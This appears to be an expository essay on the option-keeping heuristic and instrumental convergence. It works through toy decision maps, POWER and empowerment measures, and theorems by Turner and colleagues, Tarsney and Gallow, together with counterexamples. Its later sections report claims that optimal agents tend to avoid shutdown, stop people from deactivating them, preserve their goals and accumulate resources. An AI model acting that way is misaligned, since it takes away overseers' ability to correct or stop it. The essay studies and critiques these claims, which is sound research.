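# When keeping options open diverges from optimal play, and what that means for predictions of power-seeking

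## The claim under test and the ways to count open options

The option-keeping heuristic is the rule "choose the action that leaves the most options open". An option is a future course or outcome that an agent can still bring about, and an agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a chess program or a robot. A player who cannot see how a game will end may use the rule to choose a move, and an observer who does not know what an agent wants may use it to guess what the agent will do. Such guesses matter in the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), where a common argument is that capable AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, because power keeps options open.

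The rule has some support from outside AI. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, observe that a bacterium surrounded by sugar survives longer and so can move to more places, that a high-ranking chimpanzee has more mates to choose from, and that money gives a person more opportunities. In the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player is a strong guide to good play. These examples suggest that options are useful, but they do not establish that the action that leaves the most options open is the best one. The two can differ, as they do for a miser who never spends anything.

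### The argument from useful options to power-seeking

An early form of the argument appears in *The Basic AI Drives* by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007, published February 2008). Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates the reasoning with a chess-playing robot. A robot that values only chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. Space, time, matter and free energy also help it, and Omohundro added that they help with "almost all goals".

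The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that some instrumental goals, meaning goals an agent pursues as means to its final goals, raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these instrumental goals, and that someone who knows virtually nothing about a superintelligent agent's final goals may therefore still be able to predict some of its behaviour.

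Neither man writes much explicitly about power, as Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Later writers grouped the proposed instrumental goals, including keeping one's options open, under the term power-seeking, which means choosing actions because they increase the agent's ability to bring about outcomes. The argument is that open options help with almost any goal and a capable agent does what serves its goal, so a capable agent with almost any goal will keep its options open, which on a large scale means gaining power.

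The claim is weakest where it moves from an action helping an agent to the agent taking that action. An action helps if it beats doing nothing, but an optimal agent takes it only if it beats every alternative. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with air tickets: buying a ticket to San Francisco for $20,000 would get a traveller there, but so would buying one from someone else for $400. Bostrom's examples include the same condition. An agent without cheap technology may use up more in acquiring extra resources than it gains from them. His agent that wants just 32 paperclips keeps gathering resources to recheck the count, but only while no other action has a higher expected utility.

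### A fork with four endings

A small map shows the exact difference between useful and optimal. An agent stands at a fork. The left path ends at a lake. The right path leads to a junction, where it splits into three paths that end at a hut, a mill and a tower. All paths run one way, and each takes one step.

Every place on the map is a state, and every choice of path is an action. The lake, hut, mill and tower are terminal states, which the agent can never leave. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at each step it spends in the state. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward two steps away counts for a quarter as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.5, and about 98% as much at γ = 0.99. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields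 the most total discounted reward for a given reward function and discount rate.

An agent that reaches the lake after one step and stays there collects γL + γ²L + γ³L and so on, where L is the lake's reward. The sum is γL/(1 − γ). Multiplying the totals for both paths by (1 − γ)/γ leaves their order unchanged and gives a simple comparison:

- going left is worth L;
- going right is worth (1 − γ)J + γM, where J is the junction's reward and M is the highest of the three rewards beyond it.

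For a patient agent, with γ near 1, the junction's own reward hardly matters and the choice comes down to L against M.

Suppose an observer knows that the agent's goal is the lake, which gives a reward of 1, while everywhere else gives 0. Going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, so the agent always goes left, however many endings lie to the right.

Now suppose the observer knows the map but not the goal. The observer can represent that ignorance by treating the rewards as independent and identically distributed, so that each state's reward is a separate random draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four terminal states then has a 1/4 chance of holding the highest reward. Three of them lie to the right, so a patient agent goes right with probability 3/4. With n terminal states on one branch and m on the other, it takes the first branch with probability n/(n + m).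 This is an optimality probability, the chance that an action is optimal for a reward function drawn at random from a stated distribution.

The option-keeping heuristic can therefore mean two things. Claim A is that the action that leaves more options open is optimal for a given goal. Claim B is that this action is optimal for most of the goals an agent might have. At the fork, claim B holds for a patient agent under the random draw, but claim A fails for every goal whose highest reward is at the lake.

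Omohundro has stated the claim in both forms. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the drives as conditionals about one goal. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more. This is close to claim A, except that it assumes resources are useful. In his talk, the phrase "almost all goals" expresses claim B. Once we know a particular agent's goal, evidence for B may be of very little help in predicting what that agent will do. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of someone who treasures a certain oak, to whom it makes no difference that most other goals would favour cutting it down for wood.

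The claim also depends on what share of goals counts as "most". Under Tarsney's paraphrase of instrumental convergence, an agent with randomly generated goals need only be more likely than not to pursue the thing in question. *Instrumental convergence* suggests a threshold of at least 90% of goals. The fork, at 75%, meets Tarsney's threshold but not the stricter one, which would require nine endings on the right against the one at the lake.

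The random draw of rewards matters more than the threshold. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the agent's designers gave it the lake as its goal, and uses the random draw for the remaining 10%. The chance of a right turn then drops from 75% to 7.5%, even though the map and the options are the same. How the map divides the world into states also matters. If we redraw the lake as three separate shores, each a terminal state with its own random reward, the patient agent is as likely to go left as right.

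### What an extra option is worth

Optimality probability measures how often the larger branch wins, not by how much. For rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1, the average highest value among n independent draws is

n/(n + 1).

All n draws fall below x with probability xⁿ, so the highest draw has density nxⁿ⁻¹, and its average is the integral of nxⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n+1). One draw gives 1/2 on average, the best of two gives 2/3, the best of three 3/4 and the best of four 4/5. The gain from each extra option shrinks quickly, from 1/6 for the second to 1/110 for the tenth.

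This gives the loss from following the heuristic blindly at the fork. A patient agent that always turns right ends with 3/4 on average, compared with 4/5 for one that picks the best of all four endings. The gap of 1/20 comes entirely from the quarter of agents whose best ending is the lake, who lose an average of 1/5 each.

The same formula covers less patient agents. A uniform draw falls below any value x between 0 and 1 with probability x, so the chance that right is optimal equals the average of (1 − γ)J + γM, which is 1/2 + γ/4. That chance is 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) and 5/8 at γ = 0.5.

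### Four measures of open options

Counting endings works on a map this small. For larger environments researchers use several measures, and they do not always agree.

Mobility is the number of legal moves a player has in a game position. It covers only the next move, regardless of where that move leads. A count of reachable states extends further, to the different states an agent can get to within some number of steps.

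Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's next n actions can carry to its later sensor readings, with the world treated as a communication channel between them. Klyubin and colleagues present it as a generalised form of mobility. If the world contains no chance events, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about, so an agent that can bring about four has 2 bits.

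POWER, in capitals, is the measure that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built for their theorems about most goals. They start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and average the best an agent can do over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is its reward, V* is the total reward an optimal policy gains from s, and E is the average over reward functions from a stated distribution. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front converts it into something like an average reward per step. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

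On the fork map the measures come out as follows, counting "stay" as the one move available at the lake.

| Measure | Lake | Junction | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| States the agent can be in after two steps | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| One-step empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Two-step empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1.58 | 2 |
| POWER (uniform rewards, γ near 1) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 4/5 |

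The lake ranks last in all five rows. Mobility and one-step empowerment rank the junction first, while the measures with longer horizons rank the fork first. Because the fork has the most POWER, every move away from it loses some. An agent that cared only about POWER and could wait at the fork would never leave.

The measures differ more on other maps. An agent facing ten doors into the same room has a mobility of ten but an empowerment of zero, because, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes, an agent has no control where every action leads to the same next state. If the agent's only action is to press a button that sends it at random to one of six terminal states, six states are reachable but the agent cannot choose among them. Its empowerment is again zero, and its POWER under uniform rewards is 1/2, the same as at the lake. Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. If it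 cannot tell the hut from the mill, the difference between them adds nothing to its empowerment, although a reward function may value them very differently.

Turner and colleagues also object to empowerment by comparing two small environments in which the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a later one. The agent can choose the two states independently in only one of the environments. Empowerment is equal in both at every horizon, but POWER is higher where the choices are independent. They concede that a version of empowerment covering whole trajectories might fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses such a version, in which the agent also observes the state as it acts. But that formula doesn't include a goal either, so this difference from POWER remains. If all the probability is on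 the goal "be at the lake", the lake has the highest POWER on the map, but its mobility and empowerment don't change.

POWER also has a weakness, because it assumes perfect play. A lottery player could in principle pick the winning ticket, but we wouldn't normally call that the power to win. Turner and colleagues give an example with an easy state, where the agent readily finds two endings, and a hard state with three endings, two of which are each reached by only one of an astronomical number of actions. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, POWER is 2/3 at the easy state and 3/4 at the hard one. But a bounded agent, meaning one that cannot compute or find the optimal policy, will in practice find only one ending at the hard state, worth 1/2 on average, which is less than the 2/3 it can get at the easy state.

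### What each kind of evidence can test

Even a proof of claim B would not settle what real agents do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into Goal Realization (certain things would help with a wide range of goals) and Goal Pursuit (a wide range of agents would probably go after them). Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the terms of the fork, such an agent has one reward function that already includes those concerns, and the question is which action is best under it. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe also requires that agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

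Theorems about decision processes can establish claim B for whole families of reward distributions, provided the environment has the structure they assume. Simulations can estimate POWER where no proof is available, though their results also depend on which goals the researchers sample.

Testing claim A requires a fixed goal and a known best action, which stopping problems and solved games both have. A game is solved if its result under perfect play is known, either from the starting position or from every position. One perfect move that gives up options is enough to disprove claim A as a general rule, but it doesn't show how often such moves occur.

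Game programs that fall short of perfect play are bounded agents with a known goal, so they can be used to test whether counting moves is a good substitute for calculation. Agents that maximise empowerment follow a form of the heuristic by design. Their behaviour is evidence of what the heuristic leads to, but only weak evidence that an agent with some other goal would act the same way. Trained AI systems get their goals from training rather than a random draw, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. Finding out whether such systems seek power requires experiments on the systems themselves.

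## Theorems: when most goals favour the action that leaves more open

At the fork, the patient agent's 3/4 chance of turning right depended on drawing every state's reward independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues give an argument that doesn't need this assumption. They take any goal, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and compare how many of the resulting goals favour each action.

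### A map with two nearly identical sides

Their main example is a map with eight states. From the start, the agent can go to a dead end, which is a terminal state, or to a left or right junction. The left junction leads to upper left and lower left, and the right junction leads to upper right and lower right. On each side, the agent can move back and forth between the upper and lower states. It can also stay indefinitely at lower left, lower right or upper right, but not at upper left. This is the only difference between the two sides.

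Turner and colleagues describe a policy by its visit distribution, which lists how many times the agent visits each state, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ of a visit. An agent that starts at lower left and stays there makes 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) visits to it. If the agent alternates with upper left instead, it makes 1/(1 − γ²) visits to lower left and γ/(1 − γ²) to upper left. At γ = 0.5, staying gives 2 visits to lower left, while alternating gives 4/3 to lower left and 2/3 to upper left. The total is the same for every policy, so policies differ only in how they divide it among the states. A policy's value under a given goal is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by its reward.

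In this framework, an agent's options are the visit distributions it can still produce. It has one at the dead end. From the start, it has four that pass through the left junction and six through the right.

Some of these distributions are not uniquely best for any goal, and Turner and colleagues call them dominated. Alternating forever between upper right and lower right is one example, because the agent could do at least as well by staying at whichever has the higher reward. On the left, alternating is not dominated, because it is the best an agent can do there if it values only upper left.

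One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping states in pairs can turn every distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set. On this map, we swap each place on the left with its mirror image on the right. The four distributions through the left junction then become four of the six through the right junction. The other two end with the agent staying at upper right.

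### Swapping the rewards

If a goal favours going left over going right, swapping the rewards of each place and its mirror image always produces a new goal that favours right. The table shows two examples for a patient agent. The last two columns give the highest average reward per step that the agent can sustain on each side.

| Goal | Lower left | Upper left | Lower right | Upper right | Best on left | Best on right |
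|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Goal 1, swapped | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Goal 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Goal 2, swapped | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

Goal 1 favours left, and its swapped version favours right. Goal 2 favours right with or without the swap. The swap moves Goal 2's reward of 5 to upper left, where the agent can spend only every other step, so the left side is worth just 2.5.

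No goal can favour left both times. If a goal favours left, the values of the best plans on each side must satisfy

left after swap ≤ right before swap < left before swap ≤ right after swap.

The first inequality holds because, after the swap, each plan on the left earns what its mirror image on the right earned before. The middle inequality is the assumption that the goal favours left. The last holds because every plan on the left has a mirror image on the right that earns, after the swap, what the left plan earned before. The dead end keeps its reward, so it can't overtake the right side.

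Every goal that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. Two goals never share a partner, because swapping a second time restores the original goal. So at least as many goals favour right as favour left.

### What "most" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. If eight states all have different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality ranking one action at least as high as another holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second. Members that favour neither are not counted.

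This is a weak sense of "most", because a tie is enough. For example, eight goals put a reward of 1 on a single state and 0 everywhere else. Three favour left and three favour right, which is a tie. Of the other two, one favours the dead end, and the one that rewards only the start is indifferent.

The vote also compares only two actions at a time. With independent uniform rewards, a patient agent at the start goes right with probability 47%, left with probability 29% and to the dead end with probability 24%. Right beats each alternative in a pairwise vote, but the agent has a 53% chance of choosing one of the other two actions.

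The same definition applies to an observer's uncertainty about the reward function, expressed as a probability distribution. The distribution's orbit is the set of distributions that result from relabelling the states. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, relabelling leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. The vote then reduces to the claim that right is at least as likely to be optimal as left.

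Counting every member of an orbit equally is an assumption. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to pick out the members that don't reward bad power-seeking. Their theorems cannot establish how often designers would succeed.

### Results for every discount rate

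Proposition 6.6 applies the argument to POWER. If the visit distributions available at state s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones at state t, then at every discount rate s has at least as much POWER as t for most distributions over reward functions. With uniform rewards, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2 and lower right has 2/3. Lower left falls between them, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.58 near γ = 1. Lower left's POWER falls as the agent becomes more patient because the agent can't stay at upper left, which matters more over a longer future.

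Proposition 6.9 moves from states to actions. Suppose the visit distributions that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with action b. Two conclusions follow, each with its own extra condition:

- Action a leads to at least as much POWER on average, for most distributions, if the agent cannot return to its present state after taking b.
- Action a is at least as likely to be optimal, for most distributions, if the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and b only by taking one of those actions (or an exact equivalent) now.

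Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If a offers a further option that is uniquely best for some goal, the reverse claims fail whenever 0 < γ < 1, so the advantage is strict. The eight-state map meets all these conditions. Turner and colleagues suggest similar reasoning for a robot crossing a room that contains a vase: breaking the vase removes options, so most goals favour leaving it alone for the moment.

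The required symmetry is strict because the copy has to match step by step. The fork with the lake doesn't meet this requirement. An agent that goes left reaches its final place after one step, while an agent that goes right must first spend a step at the junction, and relabelling the states can't remove that difference.

This matters for an impatient agent. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the six places on that map have the rewards 10, 9.9, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Going left is optimal in 384 of the 720 possible arrangements of these rewards, although the right branch has three times as many endings. In nearly all the arrangements, the agent heads for whichever of the lake and the junction has the higher reward, and left and right are each optimal in half of these cases. The exception is when the two highest rewards are on the lake and the junction. The agent then chooses the lake even if the junction's reward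 is higher, because it can stay at the lake but would have to leave the junction for somewhere much worse. With γ near 1, going right is optimal in 540 of the 720 arrangements.

### What patience changes

At γ = 0, only the next state's reward affects the agent's choice. If rewards are identically distributed, every next state is equally likely to be the best, whatever lies beyond it, so the agent has no tendency to keep its options open. On the eight-state map, it goes left, right or to the dead end with probability 1/3 each.

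We can see the effect of patience by adding one state, a stretch of road, between the fork and the lake. The two sides now match step by step, and Proposition 6.9 applies. With independent uniform rewards, the chance that going right is optimal is 50% at γ = 0, 67.5% at γ = 0.5 and 75% near γ = 1. The chance rises even though the options on the map stay the same, because a higher γ gives the endings more weight relative to the one step before them.

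At γ = 1, that step does not count, because the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future and only the places where it ends up matter. Turner and colleagues can therefore drop the requirement that the two sides match along the way.

Theorem 6.13 uses recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Staying at the lake is one such pattern, and alternating equally between two places is another. Suppose one set of these patterns contains a copy of a smaller set, and no state in either set appears in any other long-run pattern that could be uniquely best. For most goals, an agent that maximises average reward is then at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. The fork with the lake meets these conditions, since three endings contain a copy of one.

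Turner and colleagues expect many environments to have this kind of structure. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, anything it could do forever in one room has a counterpart in each of the other two. Irregular chance events can break this match, and Turner and colleagues leave the study of sets that are only "almost similar" to future work.

The theorem is about where the agent ends up, so it doesn't always determine the first move. It does at a fork whose branches lead to separate sets of endings, but if the branches share endings, an action that gives more POWER can be a detour for most goals.

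Another gap concerns agents that are patient but not infinitely so. POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that gives strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also gives more at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave proving the same for optimality probability to later work.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single place where the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reliably reach at least one other such place, then for most goals it is at least as likely to end up somewhere else as to end up in the original place. If there is a third such place, the reverse claim fails.

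The agent may still go there. A robot that maximises average reward, for example, will tend not to idle forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room, but it may well pass through. An agent can't leave a terminal state, however, so it can avoid ending up in one only by never entering it. Environments often represent shutdown as a terminal state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid being shut down.

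A position from the video game Pac-Man illustrates this. The player dies at once by going left and can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going any other way. The example keeps the game's rules of movement but discards its usual score and lets the reward function vary. Most reward functions then favour another direction over left, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

The guarantee of at least half is a very loose lower bound here. If all the rewards are different and the agent can choose among 1,000 places to stay forever, each one has the highest reward in only 1 of every 1,000 arrangements of those rewards. However, the "game over" state also displays the final position, so dying later in a different position counts as a different ending. The result therefore supports avoiding death on the next move, but it doesn't establish that most goals favour staying alive indefinitely.

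Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, saying that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The first claim is plausible if shutdown is a single terminal state that the agent can avoid without giving anything up. Neither claim follows from the theorems for an agent that has to fight off its operators, since the outcome of that fight would be part of the map. Turner and colleagues also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

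### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney proves related results without rewards along the way or a discount rate. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, whose branches depend either on its choices or on chance, until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's position in the tree therefore determines which lotteries it can choose from.

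The observer again knows nothing about the goal. Tarsney requires the distribution over utility functions to treat all outcomes alike, give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and give zero probability to complete indifference. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

His simplest definition of power is inclusion. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Under Proposition 1, an agent with a random utility function is more likely than not to choose the position with more power.

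The larger set's best lottery is always at least as good as the smaller set's. If the best lottery is available in both positions, the agent is indifferent and picks at random. The rest of the proof shows that some goals strictly favour the larger set. The lotteries in the smaller set form a closed shape without dents, since the agent can mix any two by randomising. A flat surface can separate this shape from any lottery outside it, and the surface's direction corresponds to a utility function that ranks the outside lottery above everything in the shape. Slightly different utility functions rank it the same way, so together these goals have positive probability.

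Suppose one café serves tea and coffee, and another serves tea, coffee and cocoa. A customer who likes cocoa best goes to the second café. One who prefers tea or coffee is equally likely to go to either. If customers never rank two drinks equally, the second café attracts a random customer with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

Interiority, a more demanding definition, requires every lottery in the smaller set to lie strictly inside the larger set, with room to move in every direction. Proposition 2 states that a random agent then chooses the larger set with probability 1. The agent can take its best lottery in the smaller set, move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and still be inside the larger set. If one machine dispenses the three drinks at random with equal chances, and another lets the customer raise the chance of any drink by a few points, everyone with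 a preference will use the second.

Such an agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the larger set. But the definition can apply only if the agent cannot completely rule out any outcome using the smaller set. For example, someone who likes tea best and can already get it for certain has nothing to gain from more power.

Tarsney uses inclusion to support several familiar instrumental goals. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which gives it the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Having more money, energy or computing power may come close to satisfying interiority if it improves the chances of success at any goal, though Tarsney considers this link more tenuous.

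These definitions rank few real choices, because most choices close off something. They don't rank the branches at the fork, because one leads to the lake and the other to three different endings, so neither set of endings includes the other. Tarsney therefore adds a version of inclusion that allows relabelling, much like Turner and colleagues' copies, and proves that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. He also proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every pair of positions.

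Inclusion always holds in the extreme case of an agent with absolute power, which can bring about any outcome with certainty and so has every lottery available. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is very risky and rules out some desirable lives, such as a quiet and private one.

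### Randomly chosen desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also draws an agent's desires at random, but describes outcomes in more detail. In what he calls a grand-world decision, each possible world includes which action the agent took, and the agent may care about that, so two different actions never lead to the same world. Being alive and idle is then a different outcome from being dead, even if nothing else differs, and the inclusion argument for survival no longer works.

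Gallow assumes that the observer's expectation of how much the agent values a world is the same for every world, that values equally far above and below this average are equally likely, and that the value of one world carries no information about the value of another. Under these assumptions, an agent making a one-off choice between two actions is equally likely to prefer either one (Proposition 3). The difference between the actions' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each symmetric around the same average, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. The agent is therefore no more likely to prefer an action just because it acquires resources.

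He does find three biases. One favours actions that leave less to chance, and it appears when there are at least three actions. If the value of each world follows the same normal distribution, the spread in an action's expected utility is proportional to

√(ΣP(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability of world W given that action. This equals 1 for an action with a certain result, 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds and 0.1 for 100 equally likely worlds. Averaging over many worlds pulls the expected utility towards the middle, so an action with a certain result is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst.

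The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, their probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that with n actions, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three actions.

The second bias favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. Keeping them allows two possible worlds, and changing them leads to a third. If the three worlds' values come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Whether this extends to rational agents in general is disputed. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

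The third bias favours actions that allow more choices later, and comes closest to the option-keeping heuristic. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait. With ten prizes of independent and identically distributed value, the calculation is the same as at the fork, and the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10. This probability is the same whether the agent commits to a whole plan at the start or works backwards from what it expects to choose later.

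The biases can conflict, because distant choices often have less predictable results. In a discussion of an earlier draft, titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in one such case. At a fork with two branches, randomness can only reduce the larger branch's lead. If each of the three endings on the right became a lottery over very many worlds, their expected utilities would all be close to the average. The left branch's single ending, if still guaranteed, would beat that average half the time, so the probability of going right would fall from 3/4 towards 1/2.

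The independence assumption is also questionable, because an agent that likes one hut will probably like a similar hut nearby. If all three endings on the right always had the same value as each other, the right branch would have no advantage.

### From more choices to power over people

Gallow doubts that these biases give an AI system a reason to seize power from people. An action can leave more choices open and still make the agent less likely to survive. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a 1-in-6 chance of killing it and offers the same choice again if it survives. Playing roulette leaves open many more plans, so, all else equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. This is compatible with Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown, because in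 their setting the agent keeps its options by staying alive, whereas here it gives them up by choosing safety.

Removing humans might also leave an agent with fewer choices to make, since other agents tend to force more decisions. A plan to remove them would depend on how people responded, which could leave a lot to chance. People might also help the agent get what it wants. Gallow argues that the direction of the effect is unclear, and he doesn't show that the biases favour leaving people in control.

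He also points out that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. If you ask someone for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

Tarsney raises the related question of whether one agent's power comes at another's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks that power comes at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way. He leaves open how often this makes disempowering others a good means to most goals.

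### Sufficient conditions

Each condition below is enough for goals to favour the larger branch in the sense stated. All assume an agent that finds the best policy for its goal.

- At any discount rate, the plans on the larger branch contain a step-by-step copy of those on the smaller one, and the agent can reach either branch's states only by taking that branch now. At least as many members of every orbit then favour the larger branch as the smaller.
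- The agent maximises average reward, the larger branch's long-run patterns contain a copy of the smaller branch's, and the two branches share no states with each other or with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. The same majority then holds, even if the routes to the endings differ.
- The larger branch offers every lottery on the smaller one and at least one more. Under Tarsney's assumptions about random goals, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger, it does so with probability 1.
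- Each branch leads to a choice among certain endings, the larger branch has more of them, their values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and no value attaches to the route. The agent is then more likely to take the larger branch, as at the fork.

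## Counterexamples: when more power does not make an action more likely to be chosen

The theorems give sufficient conditions, and many ordinary choices don't meet them. In those cases, an action can lead to more POWER, or to a larger set of lotteries, without more agents choosing it. This happens for several unrelated reasons. Reaching a powerful state may require a detour. An extra option may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the action anyway. Different goals may call for different kinds of power. The number of options may depend on how we describe the world, and an agent may be unable to find the options it has.

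### A powerful place that is out of the way

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) warned in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* that agents don't always tend towards the states with the most POWER. The later version of that paper, which is the source of the theorems, proves this with a small map (Proposition B.1). The map below gives the same numbers.

An agent at a town gate can walk to an inn or to a crossroads. At the inn, it can stay for good or walk on to the crossroads. One-way paths lead from the crossroads to a harbour and a castle, both terminal states. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

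For a patient agent, the inn offers three endings (the inn itself, the harbour and the castle), so its POWER is 3/4. The crossroads offers two, so its POWER is 2/3. But the inn is the better first move only if it has the highest reward of the three endings, which is true for 1/3 of goals. An agent that prefers the harbour or the castle could go through the inn, but it would spend a step somewhere it likes less, so it goes to the crossroads instead. As a result, 2/3 of agents choose the place with less POWER.

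Let I be the inn's reward, X the crossroads' reward and M the higher of the rewards at the harbour and the castle. With totals rescaled as they were at the fork with the lake, the agent's plans are worth:

- I, if it goes to the inn and stays;
- v = (1 − γ)X + γM, if it goes straight to the crossroads and on to the better ending;
- (1 − γ)I + γv, if it goes to the inn and then to the crossroads.

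The last plan's value is a weighted average of the other two, so this plan can never beat both. It is dominated, in Turner and colleagues' sense, for an agent at the gate. Yet the path from the inn to the crossroads gives the inn its high POWER.

The mismatch does not require an extremely patient agent. The probability that I exceeds v is 1/2 − γ/6. The inn's POWER, the average of the larger of I and v, is 2/3 + γ²/12, while the crossroads' POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

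| Discount rate γ | POWER at the inn | POWER at the crossroads | Chance that the inn is the better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 35% |
| near 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |

As the agent becomes more patient, the inn gains POWER and loses visitors.

Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal value, while optimality probability measures something like its median. To see this, compare the best the agent can do after each first move, for each goal. At γ = 0.99, for the third of goals that rank the inn highest, the agent does better by about 0.25 on average if it starts with the inn. For the other two-thirds, it does worse by only about 0.004, because one step is wasted. Averaged over all goals, starting with the inn is better by about 0.08, but the median difference slightly favours the crossroads.

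An agent that must move before it learns its goal is right to go by the average. It would go to the inn, because it could then choose the best of three endings instead of two. An agent that already knows its goal gains nothing from the extra endings. Predictions about capable AI systems usually concern the second kind of agent, whose goal is settled but unknown to the observer, so a high average can mislead the observer about which action the agent will choose.

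The problem is general, because Turner and colleagues prove that, in the limit of patience, a state always has at least as much POWER as any state it can reach. A stop on the way to somewhere useful therefore has at least as much POWER as the useful place, even if no agent would go that way. The 2019 version also suggests a fix, dropping every plan that is dominated from the agent's starting point before calculating POWER. On the town map, this removes the path from the inn to the crossroads. The inn's POWER then falls to 1/2, the crossroads keeps its 2/3, and POWER matches what most agents do. The drawback is that a place's POWER now depends on where the agent starts.

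POWER and optimality can still diverge when the claim covers "most" reward distributions instead of one. The inn's endings include both of the crossroads' endings and one more, so the inn has at least as much POWER for most distributions. If going to the inn were also at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, this would have to be true for independent uniform rewards, because their orbit has only one member. It isn't true for those rewards on this map (Proposition B.4).

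All of this is consistent with the positive theorems. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply, because an agent that goes through the inn reaches the harbour a step late, so the plans on the two sides don't match step by step. Theorem 6.13 applies and correctly predicts that patient agents tend to end up at the harbour or the castle rather than the inn, but it doesn't cover the route they take. Turner and colleagues expect the safer kind of case, a fork whose branches lead to separate sets of endings, to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

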